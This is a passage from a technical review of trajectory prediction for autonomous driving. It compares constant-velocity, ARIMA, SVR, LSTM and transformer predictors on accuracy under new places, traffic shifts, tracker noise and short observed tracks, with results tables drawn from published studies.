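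A *bypass*, or skip connection, sends part of the input directly to the output layer. Altché and de La Fortelle did this with the car's current position and speed, so that the LSTM only had to model changes from steady driving. The lateral error one second ahead was 0.11 m with the bypass and 0.80 m without it. At ten seconds the errors were 0.73 m and 1.03 m, and the bypass didn't improve the forecast of longitudinal speed. The comparison may exaggerate the bypass's effect even at one second, because the network that had the bypass and a second LSTM layer had a lateral error of 1.25 m. Small changes in design evidently caused large differences for reasons other than the bypass. The test cars came from the same road as the training cars, so these figures don't measure extrapolation.

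The network can also forecast acceleration. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Intention-aware Long Horizon Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles using Dual LSTM Networks*, add the forecast accelerations up into speeds, and the speeds into positions:

v̂(t+1) = v̂(t) + â(t+1) × Δt

ŷ(t+1) = ŷ(t) + v̂(t+1) × Δt

A car holding any constant speed has zero acceleration. The remaining limit on the predicted acceleration â does little harm, since real vehicles can only brake or accelerate so fast. But integrating acceleration twice to get position magnifies small errors. A constant error of 0.2 m/s² puts the predicted position off by 2.5 m after five seconds. On one of the standard freeway recordings, Xin and colleagues report a longitudinal RMSE of 5.77 m at five seconds and suggest that forecasting acceleration works better than forecasting speed or position directly.

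Toller and colleagues recommend bypasses. They also suggest replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit, but warn that this can make gradients explode during training. These designs remove a guaranteed error for fast agents, but none ensures a correct forecast outside the training data. The gates still receive inputs unlike any in training, and the river results show that gates can respond badly to such inputs.

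### Accuracy on similar data, 2018 to 2022

Transformers have overtaken LSTMs as vehicle predictors, so the results that established LSTMs are now historical. Many of those results use NGSIM, a set of camera recordings of two Californian freeways from 2005. Deo and Trivedi gave their network 3 s of each track and forecast the next 5 s. To compare it fairly with methods that make a single prediction, they scored only its forecast for the most probable manoeuvre. Their constant-velocity baseline was a Kalman filter, which smooths the track before extending it. The table gives the RMSE at each horizon.

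| Time ahead | Constant velocity | LSTM with manoeuvres | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.73 m | 0.58 m | 21% |
| 2 s | 1.78 m | 1.26 m | 29% |
| 3 s | 3.13 m | 2.12 m | 32% |
| 4 s | 4.78 m | 3.24 m | 32% |
| 5 s | 6.68 m | 4.66 m | 30% |

The LSTM's lead in metres grows at every horizon, but its relative lead stops growing after three seconds. The test set was a quarter of the trajectories from each recording, so the test cars drove on the same roads and in the same traffic as the training cars. Some had probably appeared in the training data as neighbours of those cars. The table therefore shows how well an LSTM can perform with almost no distribution shift.

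Altché and de La Fortelle used one of the two freeways and forecast 10 s ahead. The lateral RMSE was 0.73 m for their main network and 0.65 m for the average of four networks. They caution that steady driving dominates this score, since most cars stay in their lane. When a car did change lane, the forecast sometimes lagged by 8 or 9 s, effectively leaving only 1 or 2 s of warning.

An LSTM can improve more on a constant-velocity model at intersections, because many cars turn there. Abdelraouf and colleagues forecast vehicles for 3 s at a large signalised intersection in Orlando. The average displacement error was 4.70 ft (1.43 m) for constant velocity and 2.71 ft (0.83 m) for a probabilistic model that divides the road into 3 ft squares and looks up where earlier cars went. An LSTM encoder-decoder's error was 1.25 ft (0.38 m), 73% below constant velocity. All the data came from one hour of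 drone video, and the inputs included each vehicle's position, so the network could learn the lanes of this intersection. What it learned about those lanes would be useless or misleading at another intersection.

Zyner and colleagues ran a harder test. They used lidar on a parked car to record nearly 24,000 vehicles at five roundabouts in Sydney, then trained a network on four of the roundabouts and tested it on the fifth. The network received only 0.56 s of motion as each car entered and forecast the next 4.8 s. They also reported results for the worst 5% and 1% of tracks. The network's figures in this table are for the path it ranked most likely.

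| Movement | Predictor | Mean error | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Constant velocity | 2.30 m | 5.01 m | 10.44 m |
| All | Recurrent network | 1.34 m | 3.37 m | 6.48 m |
| Straight on | Constant velocity | 2.02 m | 3.76 m | 5.63 m |
| Straight on | Recurrent network | 1.29 m | 3.15 m | 6.48 m |
| Right turn | Constant velocity | 8.46 m | 12.62 m | 13.36 m |
| Right turn | Recurrent network | 2.21 m | 4.96 m | 6.90 m |

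The network's largest advantage was on right turns, which in Australia are the longest path around a roundabout and where a straight-line forecast fails completely. The right-turn result comes from 222 cars, so its worst 1% is two cars. For the more than 5,000 cars going straight on, the network had a lower mean error than constant velocity but a higher error on the worst 1%. A planner that sets its safety margin by those rare cases would need a larger margin with the network than with constant velocity.

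Those failures seem to come mainly from predicting the wrong exit. Scoring the best of the network's ranked paths, instead of the one ranked most likely, reduced the worst 1% of straight-on errors from 6.48 to 4.28 m. The correct path was often in the list but ranked below another. A constant-velocity model can't make this error when a car goes straight on, because it never predicts a turn.

All of these gains are for vehicles and don't necessarily carry over to pedestrians. Constant velocity predicted pedestrian movement better than the learned models in the Tartu recordings and in Gadzhiev and Morochko's tests, and an LSTM can fail badly on a pedestrian scene missing from its training data.

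### Recurrent predictors in 2025 and 2026

Recurrent networks are still used in driving research. Trajectron++ combines them with a graph of the agents and their surroundings. In their 2025 survey, Abdel Madjid and colleagues count it among the top-performing solutions, along with a transformer and MultiPath++, a model from Waymo's research group.

Research papers are an unreliable guide to what runs in cars. The survey says it is hard to tell which algorithms companies use in practice, and that commercial developers prioritize running in real time and at reasonable cost. Small LSTMs suit those constraints. Lindemann and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also use them to make forecasts in their work on safety guarantees.

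One version of xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, replaces the sigmoid in the input gate with an exponential function, so the gate's value can exceed 1. Baste and colleagues considered whether this would solve the problem they had found with extreme rainfall, but they point out that xLSTM needs extra steps to keep its memory stable, and that these steps bring back a form of saturation. In their own experiments, the design that responded best to extreme rain was a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional river model, which then computes the flow. When rainfall in three of the largest simulated one-day storms rose by 39%, the hybrid's forecast rose by 51% and the plain LSTM's by only 6%.

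## Errors in new places and different traffic

A fair comparison of the four families would train ARIMA, support vector regression (SVR), a plain RNN and an LSTM on tracks from one place and test them all in another. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest is a shipping study, *AIS data-driven ship trajectory prediction modelling and analysis* (Li, Jiao and Yang, 2023), which tests twelve methods, including SVR, an RNN and an LSTM but not ARIMA, on the positions that ships broadcast by radio. The tracks come from an ordinary channel, a busy archipelago and a port area, all in China. Li and colleagues wanted to know which method suits each kind of traffic, not how well a method trained on one kind predicts another.

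Other studies compare two of the families at a time. *Intelligent Trajectory Design for RIS-NOMA aided Multi-robot Communications* (2022) fits ARIMA and an LSTM to the first four fifths of the same position data, then combines them because ARIMA handles linear sequences well and has no vanishing gradients. *Sine-SSA-BP Ship Trajectory Prediction Based on Chaotic Mapping Improved Sparrow Search Algorithm* runs an SVM and an LSTM on the same ship tracks, one of which has many turns. In *Attention-LSTM based prediction model for aircraft 4-D trajectory*, the SVM's altitude error is about nine times that of a plain neural network. In the ship and aircraft papers, the SVM is a baseline for a new model, and researchers have little incentive to tune a baseline well. Evidence of how a shift affects each family therefore has to come from studies of one or two families at a time, and from the models'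 formulas where no measurements exist.

### An LSTM in an unfamiliar pedestrian scene

Schöller and colleagues, whose results for constant velocity and linear regression appeared in the section on ARIMA, also provide the clearest measurement for LSTMs. They tested neural networks on five scenes from university campuses and pedestrian zones, each with its own walkways and obstacles. As with the linear regression, they held out each scene in turn, so they always tested a network on a scene that was not in its training data.

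Their LSTM had three layers of 128 units. It took absolute positions one at a time, was trained with teacher forcing, and forecast recursively. They also tested a feed-forward network, which takes all eight positions at once and outputs the twelve future steps directly. The third model was RED, a published model with a recurrent encoder and direct output. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres.

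| Held-out scene | Constant velocity | Linear regression | Feed-forward network | LSTM | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-Uni | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 2.91 | 0.47 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| UCY-Uni | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

On two scenes the LSTM matched constant velocity or did slightly better, but on Hotel its error was almost eleven times as large. Its predicted position at the last step was off by 6.07 m on average, compared with 0.51 m for constant velocity. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers 6.2 m over the forecast period, so predicting that everybody stands still might have worked about as well.

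Hotel was also the scene where constant velocity did best, so the people there were not hard to predict, but the LSTM fitted them badly. This scene accounts for most of the gap between the two methods' averages. Excluding it lowers the LSTM's average error from 0.99 m to 0.51 m and raises constant velocity's from 0.39 m to 0.42 m.

Schöller and colleagues traced the failure to patterns the networks had learned from the training scenes. In their plots of the tracks, most people in the other four scenes walked horizontally, while most people at Hotel walked vertically. The networks had no map, but absolute positions can partly substitute for one. If everyone near certain coordinates heads east, a network can learn to predict eastward movement there, then do the same at another site where those coordinates refer to a different place. Even a network that ignores location can learn that people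 usually walk east or west.

To test this, they trained RED without its usual data augmentation (artificial changes to the training tracks). They first replaced absolute positions with displacements, which removes the location. They then also rotated each training track by a random angle, so that no direction was more common than another. They rotated each track only once, which kept the amount of training data the same.

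| Input to RED | ADE on Hotel | FDE on Hotel | Average ADE, five scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 1.59 m | 2.80 m | 0.79 m |
| Displacements | 0.45 m | 0.92 m | 0.44 m |
| Displacements with random rotations | 0.30 m | 0.56 m | 0.41 m |
| Constant velocity, for comparison | 0.27 m | 0.51 m | 0.39 m |

Displacements alone account for 1.14 m of the 1.29 m improvement on Hotel. This suggests that tying motion to particular coordinates increased the error more than preferring certain directions did, although the directional preference still added 50%. The paper gives the same three Hotel ADE values for the feed-forward network, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The final displacement errors (FDE) of the two networks differ slightly but fall in the same way, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the repeated ADE values.

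The repaired network still didn't beat constant velocity and had mostly learned to imitate it. About 80% of the influence on RED's forecast came from the latest displacement, and its average error was essentially unchanged, at 0.40 m, when that was its only input. When Schöller and colleagues added the past tracks of the twelve nearest people, RED's average error rose from 0.41 to 0.45 m. Even with the neighbours' true future positions, it was 0.44 m. On these recordings, extra inputs offered a network little benefit and gave it more chances to learn patterns that held only in the training scenes.

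Published models that output 20 guesses did no better on average than constant velocity. For a fair comparison, Schöller and colleagues also gave constant velocity 20 guesses, by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 25° to its direction. Its best-of-20 ADE was 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN, a generative network that samples possible paths. Social GAN had the lower error on three of the five scenes, but constant velocity had the lower average error because of its results on ETH-Uni and Hotel. Here too, the ranking depends on which scenes the researchers had.

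This result has several limits. Schöller and colleagues did not retrain the LSTM on displacements and rotated tracks, so the 2.91 m error comes from an LSTM with a flaw that engineers know how to reduce. Part of the error may also come from recursion. The feed-forward network used absolute positions too, but its Hotel error was 1.59 m, and Schöller and colleagues suspect that the LSTM did worse because its errors accumulated from step to step. The dataset also covers only pedestrians, and its five scenes provide limited evidence about new places in general. Schöller and colleagues suggest that interactions involving vehicles may be much more predictable, because vehicles move in highly structured environments.

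### Vehicles at other junctions and in other cities

Learned models usually predict vehicle trajectories more accurately than a constant-velocity model, but the freeway and intersection results in the previous section come from the same roads as the training data. The Sydney roundabout study by Zyner and colleagues is better evidence of accuracy at new sites, because the network had a lower mean error than constant velocity at a roundabout it had not been trained on. A learned model can therefore keep its advantage at a new site, at least when drivers have to follow a bend that a straight-line forecast misses.

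An obvious test for motorways would be to train an LSTM on NGSIM, recorded in California, and run it on highD, recorded in Germany, but no one seems to have published such a result. *Vehicle trajectory prediction in top-view image sequences based on deep learning method* (2021) lists RMSEs of 2.91 to 3.41 m at five seconds for four earlier LSTM-based models on highD, lower than the 4.66 m that Deo and Trivedi report on NGSIM. This may mean that German motorway traffic is easier to predict, or that the models are better. These separate results don't show how well a network trained in one country would predict traffic in the other.

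Zhang (2024), in *Exploring rounD Dataset for Domain Generalization in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, used drone recordings of four types of German roundabout. Type 0 has a single lane, type 1 has spiral lanes that guide vehicles into the correct lane before they enter, and types 2 and 9 have similar layouts but differ in rotation and scale. Zhang trained an LSTM on each type and tested it on all four, with one second of observation and one second of forecast. The table gives the LSTM's ADE in metres.

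| Trained on | Tested on type 0 | Tested on type 1 | Tested on type 2 | Tested on type 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Type 1 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Type 2 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Type 9 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

In each column, the error is lowest where the training and test types match. This comparison controls for difficulty, because all the networks in a column are tested on the same traffic. The LSTM's error averaged 0.71 m on the roundabout type it was trained on and 1.22 m on the others, a rise of 73%. Zhang's own model combines a graph of surrounding vehicles with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state. Its average error doubled, from 0.53 to 1.06 m, but it was still more accurate than the LSTM on roundabout types not used in training.

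Relative coordinates did not prevent the loss of accuracy. Zhang expressed positions relative to the target vehicle and rotated them to its direction of travel, much as Schöller and colleagues recommend for pedestrians. This removes information about a roundabout's location and orientation, but not about its curvature, the number of lanes or where drivers brake. The LSTM trained on type 2 did better on type 9, which has a similar layout, than on types 0 and 1.

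More data from one type of roundabout didn't make up for a mismatch with the type being tested, either. Type 2 supplied about 1.7 million records and type 1 only about 0.1 million, yet on type 0 the LSTM trained on type 2 had a larger error (1.35 m) than the one trained on type 1 (1.12 m).

The pattern across the table is more trustworthy than any single value in it. The LSTM trained and tested on type 9 has an ADE of 0.63 m but a final error of only 0.41 m, which is possible but odd, since forecasts normally get worse with time. Zhang's printed formula for ADE also differs from the usual one, and there is no constant-velocity baseline to check the figures against.

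Moving between cities has a similar effect on newer models. *STraj* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Argoverse 1, a driving dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh. The data from both cities share the same recording equipment and format, so the comparison mainly reflects differences between the cities. LaneGCN, a graph network that uses lanes and neighbouring vehicles, forecast three seconds from two observed seconds. Its ADE with one guess was as follows:

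| | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Pittsburgh | 1.50 m | 2.68 m |
| Trained in Miami | 2.32 m | 1.72 m |

The Pittsburgh model's error was 1.18 m, or 79%, higher in Miami than in Pittsburgh. The paper reports 44% because it divides the increase by the larger error. A model trained in Miami had an error of 1.72 m there, so about 0.22 m of the increase comes from Miami being harder to predict, and the other 0.96 m comes from training in Pittsburgh instead of Miami. The newer HPNet had a lower error than LaneGCN in both cities when the models were trained and tested in the same city. When trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Miami, however, HPNet had an error of 2.74 m, slightly higher than LaneGCN's.

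Zhang and colleagues also tried to adapt the models using tracks from the new city, with their futures withheld. The model forecasts these tracks, then trains further on its most consistent forecasts as if they were true. For LaneGCN, this lowered the error in Pittsburgh from 2.32 to 1.96 m. In Miami, it raised the error with one guess from 2.68 to 2.89 m but lowered the error of the best of six guesses from 2.08 to 1.41 m. A planner that uses only the most likely path would therefore do worse with the adapted model in Miami. *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022) also reports significantly larger errors for a graph-based vehicle predictor in unseen scenarios.

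### Argoverse 2 to Waymo and back

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three models on the Waymo dataset and tested them on Argoverse 2, the reverse of their earlier test. Waymo provided about 472,000 training scenarios, more than twice as many as Argoverse 2. They expected the larger training set to produce more robust models, which seems reasonable because it should cover more situations. To make the datasets comparable, they used 5 s of observation, 4.1 s of forecast and only the map features that both contain.

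The largest model, QCNet, has about 7.6 million parameters, Forecast-MAE has 1.9 million, and Yao and colleagues' own model, EP, has 0.35 million. EP represents tracks and roads as polynomials, smooth curves with a few coefficients, so it can't fit every jitter in the recordings. Yao and colleagues call such a built-in restriction an inductive bias. The best version of EP also learned equally from every agent in a scene, not just from the one scored in the benchmark.

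The results contradicted their expectation. After training on Argoverse 2, this version of EP had a slightly lower error on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. After training on Waymo, its error was 0.64 m, or 78%, higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo. Adding the reported changes to the errors on the home datasets gives these single-guess ADEs.

| EP | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
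| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.14 m |
| Trained on Waymo | 1.46 m | 0.82 m |

The result is much less surprising when the models are compared on the same test set. On Waymo, the model trained on Argoverse 2 had a 39% higher error than the model trained on Waymo. Its error didn't rise when it was moved to Waymo, but only because Waymo's scenarios were easier. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo model had a 26% higher error than the local one. By this measure, the Waymo model, which was trained on the larger dataset, transferred slightly better, and about half of its 0.64 m increase in error came from the harder test set. These percentages are rough because the two local models had different amounts of training data.

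When trained on Waymo, QCNet had a best-of-six final error of 0.70 m on Waymo and 1.21 m on Argoverse 2. A QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 also had an error of 0.70 m on that dataset, so almost all of the increase reflects poor transfer rather than a harder dataset. EP's error rose less, from 0.80 to 1.20 m, so the larger QCNet lost its lead on Argoverse 2. QCNet was at some disadvantage, though, because memory limits forced Yao and colleagues to restrict its input to the 50 agents and 80 map elements nearest to the recording car.

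There are two proposed explanations for the weak transfer from Waymo. The first is that Waymo's creators chose scenarios with difficult behaviour in the part to be forecast, and extending the observation from the benchmark's usual 1.1 s to 5 s may have moved the braking and turning into the observed part, leaving easier futures to learn from. The second is that Argoverse 2 has noisier tracks. Neither explanation is settled, because the datasets differ in both respects.

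### Dividing one dataset in different ways

Navarro and colleagues avoid differences between datasets by using only Waymo scenarios. Their benchmark, ControlledShifts, compares the three divisions described earlier (many background agents, high safety relevance and unusual road layouts) with a random division as the control.

The tests covered four transformers and a *history-only* baseline, the simple network that receives no map or neighbour data. The table compares errors on the held-out scenes with errors on familiar ones. Final error is measured for the best of six predictions, and the averages are means of the models' percentage changes.

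| Held-out scenes | Final error, all five models | Final error, four transformers | Final error, history-only | Collision rate, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1% | −0.2% |
| Many background agents, deleted | +21% | +23% | +12% | −22% |
| High safety relevance | +11% | +13% | +3% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13% | +17% | −5% | −5% |

The changes in the first row are near zero, so the other increases are unlikely to come only from random differences between samples of scenes. Because the published averages include the history-only baseline, they make the transformers look a little more robust than they are.

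Errors rose when background agents were deleted, even though, according to human annotators, those agents had no effect on what the recording car did. A predictor that understood the scene should have forecast almost as well without them. The collision rate fell, which may be because there were fewer agents to collide with. On the unusual layouts, errors rose even though the test roads were simpler than the training roads. Navarro and colleagues point out that a model must still predict braking and acceleration well on a straight, fast corridor.

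The safety-relevant scenes produced the smallest rise in final error but the largest rise in collision rate, from 4.9% to 6.0% of cases on average, so displacement error alone would have missed most of the deterioration. Some increase is expected where more paths cross, because a forecast with the same error is more likely to collide with someone. But the history-only baseline's collision rate rose by 8%, while the transformers' rose by 30% on average.

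The history-only baseline lost less accuracy than the transformers in all three shifted divisions. It can't learn to depend on the map or on neighbours, so changes in them affect it only through the motion they cause. But it was far less accurate to begin with. In the safety-relevant scenes, its final error was 11.29 m, compared with 2.36 m for Wayformer, the most accurate transformer.

The quality and stability scores described earlier separate these properties. Wayformer's final error in the safety-relevant division shows how they work, with the history-only baseline as the reference for quality and Wayformer's own error under the random division as the reference for stability:

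quality = √( (10.96 / 2.11) × (11.29 / 2.36) ) ≈ 5.0

stability = √( (2.31 / 2.11) × (2.33 / 2.36) ) ≈ 1.04

In each line, the first ratio is for familiar scenes and the second is for held-out scenes. The denominator is the model's error in metres. The same calculation for collision rate gives Wayformer a quality of 0.87, which is worse than the baseline. Navarro and colleagues average these values over five error measures to get a score for each division. Averaging the scores for the three shifts gives this ranking.

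| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| History-only baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The stability score can be misleading. Wayformer's final error rose by 11% between familiar and held-out scenes, but its score of 1.04 suggests no loss. The score exceeds 1 because Wayformer happened to do better on the familiar scenes in this division than on those in the random one, and in the geometric mean that gain cancels the loss.

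The baseline's first place for stability is also doubtful. It comes entirely from the road-layout division, where the baseline scored 1.19. The baseline's final error on familiar scenes was 8.04 m in that division and 10.56 m in the random division, and none of the transformers improved nearly as much. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division, so the baseline may have had a lucky training run. They attribute every difference between divisions to the shift, but they would need repeated runs to support that.

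### How the four families respond

Most of these tests change several things at once. Zhang found that the roundabouts differed in layout and in how often drivers accelerated and braked. A change in how often drivers manoeuvre can raise errors even if speeds, directions and roads stay the same.

Suppose pedestrians approach a kerb at 1.3 m/s, and 10% of them stop while the rest walk another 6.24 m over 4.8 s. If their observed tracks are identical, a network that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average distance, 5.62 m. Its RMSE at the last step is 1.87 m, slightly better than the 1.97 m of a constant-velocity forecast. At another kerb 30% stop, and the network's RMSE rises to 3.12 m. Retraining it there would reduce this only to 2.86 m. Most of the increase is therefore unavoidable for any single forecast from these inputs, because it is harder to predict whether a pedestrian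 will stop. The network still beats constant velocity, whose RMSE rises to 3.42 m. If fewer people stopped than in training, constant velocity would improve relative to the network. At a kerb where nobody stops, its forecast would be exact and the network's would be 0.62 m short.

The table below lists the measurements alongside what each method's formula implies. The figures for new speeds are for the runner at 4 m/s among walkers, and "short" means behind the runner's true position after twelve steps. The SVR figures and the LSTM's maximum depend on the illustrative parameters chosen earlier.

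| Predictor | New speeds | New directions | New road layouts | Different frequency of manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,2,0), the constant-velocity model | Exact if the speed is steady (derived) | No loss: 0.27 m on Hotel, its best scene (measured) | No learned layout to mislead it, but it misses bends: 8.46 m on right turns at the Sydney test roundabout (measured) | Error grows with the share of agents that stop or turn (derived) |
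| ARIMA or linear regression fitted to many tracks | ARIMA(1,1,0) drifts back to walking pace: 6 m short (derived) | Linear regression: 0.39 m on Hotel, against 0.27 m for constant velocity (measured) | Typical turns learned at old sites may not suit new ones (derived) | Weights and error intervals still reflect the old mix (derived) |
| SVM or SVR with a Gaussian kernel | SVR returns to a constant: about 13 m short (derived) | SVR returns to the same constant if the inputs depend on direction (derived) | SVR returns to the same constant if the inputs include unfamiliar positions (derived) | A classifier's 80% probability of a violation can really mean 4% (derived) |
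| RNN or LSTM given absolute positions | Output has a fixed maximum: at least 7.2 m short (derived) | LSTM: 2.91 m on Hotel, where the location was new too (measured) | Links between coordinates and motion no longer hold (derived) | Forecasts lean towards the old mix (derived) |
| RNN or LSTM given relative inputs | The maximum remains, but does less harm if the network only corrects constant velocity (derived) | RED with random rotations: 0.30 m on Hotel (measured) | LSTM error 73% higher on other roundabout types (measured) | Forecasts lean towards the old mix (derived) |

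## Errors that begin in the observed track

A predictor can fail on an ordinary pedestrian in a familiar street if the track it receives is wrong. Most training tracks are cleaned offline, where later frames can be used to correct earlier ones, but a moving car must predict before those later frames arrive. Its tracker gives positions that are a few centimetres off, misses frames, and detects some people only when they are already close. It may also confuse two people or mistake a person for something else.

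### Position noise

A constant-velocity model multiplies an error in the last displacement by the number of steps ahead. If the tracker misplaces the second-to-last position by 0.05 m, the forecast at step 12 is off by 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 m. If it misplaces the last position instead, the starting point is wrong as well, and the error is 0.65 m.

The same calculation works for other linear predictors. The table assumes that only the last of eight positions is wrong, by 0.05 m.

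| Predictor | Multiplier at step 12 | Error at step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays where it is, ARIMA(0,1,0) | 1 | 0.05 m |
| Average velocity over all eight positions | 2.7 | 0.14 m |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) fitted to walkers, φ = 0.9 | 7.5 | 0.37 m |
| Constant velocity, ARIMA(0,2,0) | 13 | 0.65 m |
| Constant acceleration, ARIMA(0,3,0) | 91 | 4.55 m |

Each extra difference makes the forecast less dependent on the training data but more sensitive to noise. The model that predicted the runner would slow to walking pace also predicts a slowdown towards walking pace after a false burst of speed, so its forecast contains less of the error than a constant-velocity forecast does.

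Faster sampling makes the problem worse. At ten positions a second, a forecast 4.8 s ahead has 48 steps, so the same 0.05 m error in the last displacement grows to 2.4 m. Measuring the displacement over four frames instead of one brings the error back to 0.6 m, but the forecast then reacts more slowly when someone actually changes speed.

Noise can change the label a support vector machine gives when recognising lane changes. The earlier example used a sideways speed threshold of 0.4 m/s. At ten frames a second, a sideways error of 0.05 m in one position looks like 0.5 m/s, so a car driving straight ahead crosses the threshold. Averaging over several frames mostly removes this error, because the next displacement is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction. But the two errors raise the variance, which Mandalia and Salvucci's classifier used to detect lane changes.

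Noise alone can push the input to a support vector regression (SVR) model outside its training range. The same 0.5 m/s error makes a walker at 1.8 m/s appear to move at 2.3 m/s. The kernel value of the fastest support vector then falls from 1 to 0.61, and the forecast starts to drift towards the model's constant term.

A recurrent network could learn to average out noise, but only if its training tracks contain some. In clean tracks, the latest displacement is the best guide to the next one. RED relied mostly on that displacement in the tests by Schöller and colleagues, so it would probably pass on most of the noise in it. Likewise, if engineers estimate ARIMA's moving-average terms from clean tracks, the fitted model hardly smooths at all, because those tracks contain little noise.

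Small changes to a past path increase the forecast error most when they reinforce one another. If every position can be off by up to 0.05 m, a constant-velocity forecast is worst when the last position is too far forward and the one before it is too far back, which produces an error of 1.25 m at step 12. There is no such simple formula for a neural network's worst-case error, and training on clean tracks doesn't limit how sharply its forecast changes between two nearly identical inputs.

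### Missing samples

The effect of a gap depends on how the software fills it. In the ARIMA example, treating the remaining positions as evenly spaced made a walker appear to move at twice her speed. Entering a zero for a missing displacement instead makes someone walking at 0.52 m per step appear to have stopped, and a constant-velocity prediction then places her 6.2 m short of her true position after twelve steps.

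*Latent Space Model for Road Networks to Predict Time-Varying Traffic* (Deng, Shahabi and colleagues, 2016) compares ARIMA and SVR on incomplete data, though it forecasts the speed of traffic on each stretch of road, not the paths of agents. It fits a separate model to each stretch using March 2014 readings from sensors under the roads of Los Angeles County, and tests on readings from April. ARIMA had a lower error than SVR only when less than 10% of the training data was missing.

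Missing readings at prediction time also hurt ARIMA more than SVR. Some had entered the models as zeros, and when Deng and colleagues replaced these with estimates, ARIMA improved a lot and SVR only slightly. They attribute the difference to ARIMA's reliance on a weighted average of recent readings, which gives a false zero the same weight as a real reading. SVR's kernel limits the effect of an odd value. If the kernel is Gaussian, a zero far from the training data pushes the forecast towards a constant, which may be a reasonable guess for traffic speed on a given road. This is riskier for an agent's path, because it can forecast walking pace for a runner.

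A recurrent network still produces a forecast when a frame is missing, but unless its input includes the elapsed time, it processes the next position the same way whether 0.4 or 0.8 s has passed.

### Short histories

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the car's sensors have recorded only a very short track, just when a forecast matters most. A model trained on full-length tracks then has less information than usual and an input shorter than any in its training data.

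Xu and Fu separated the two effects in *Adapting to Length Shift*. They trained two transformer predictors, AgentFormer and HiVT, on full-length tracks, tested them on shorter ones, and compared each with a copy trained on tracks of the shorter length. The table gives the average displacement error for the best of five predictions from AgentFormer, on vehicles from the nuScenes dataset, and the best of six from HiVT, on Argoverse 1. The last column is for FlexiLength, Xu and Fu's own remedy.

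| Predictor | Positions observed | Trained on full length | Trained on this length | FlexiLength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 2 | 2.26 m | 2.02 m | 1.92 m |
| AgentFormer | 3 | 2.00 m | 1.93 m | 1.88 m |
| AgentFormer | 4 (full) | 1.86 m | 1.86 m | 1.83 m |
| HiVT | 10 | 1.23 m | 0.92 m | 0.81 m |
| HiVT | 20 | 0.91 m | 0.81 m | 0.72 m |
| HiVT | 30 (full) | 0.69 m | 0.69 m | 0.65 m |

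When AgentFormer received two observed positions instead of four, its error rose by 0.40 m. A copy trained on two positions was only 0.16 m worse than the full-length model, so the mismatch between training and test lengths caused the other 0.24 m. For HiVT with ten positions, the mismatch accounts for 0.31 m of a 0.54 m increase. HiVT's final error was 1.48 m with the mismatch and 1.43 m without it, so most of the effect was on the earlier part of the forecast. The HiVT lengths are uncertain because Xu and Fu describe the Argoverse 1 task as having 20 observed positions but report results for 30.

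Errors on short tracks have been attributed to two parts of the transformer. The first is the code that marks each position's place in the sequence, which in AgentFormer depends on the number of positions. The second is the step that rescales the network's internal values, which uses statistics that change with the length of the track. After extra training on tracks of two positions, AgentFormer's error at that length fell to 2.10 m, but its error with all four positions rose from 1.86 to 2.28 m.

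FlexiLength trains on short, medium and long versions of each track at once. The network uses mostly the same weights for all three, but each length has its own positional encodings and normalization. The network also learns to make its forecast from a short track match its forecast from the long one. This matching step matters most, since without it the error with only two observed positions was 2.23 m, almost as bad as with no remedy. The main drawback is longer training.

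Xu and Fu did not test any of the four families. A short track hardly affects a constant-velocity model, which uses only two positions. Standard SVR can't run on a short track unless someone fills in the missing inputs, and the filled-in values may be unlike anything in its training data.

An LSTM accepts a track of any length, but its memory takes a few steps to settle. In the one-number network from the section on recurrent networks, for example, the hidden value for a pedestrian moving steadily at 0.5 m per step is 0.62 after two observations and 0.69 after eight. An output layer fitted to eight-step tracks would convert 0.62 to a steady pace of 0.42 m per step, and its forecast would be about 1 m short after twelve steps. Mixing track lengths in training should reduce this error, though it can't restore the information that a short track lacks.

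### Detected tracks in Tartu

Zabolotnii and colleagues tested published pedestrian predictors on the Tartu recordings, using tracks from a car's own software. A detector found people in the raw lidar data, and a simple tracker based on moving averages linked the detections. The team judged these tracks too error-prone for training, so they used models that others had trained on clean pedestrian data.

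The learned models lost much of their advantage over constant velocity. The table compares published results on the annotated ETH and UCY recordings with results on the detected tracks.

| Predictor | Annotated tracks, best of 20 guesses | Detected tracks, best of 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, one guess | 0.52 m | 1.61 m |
| PECNet | 0.29 m | 1.56 m |
| SGNet | 0.18 m | 1.30 m |
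| GATraj | 0.17 m | 0.92 m |

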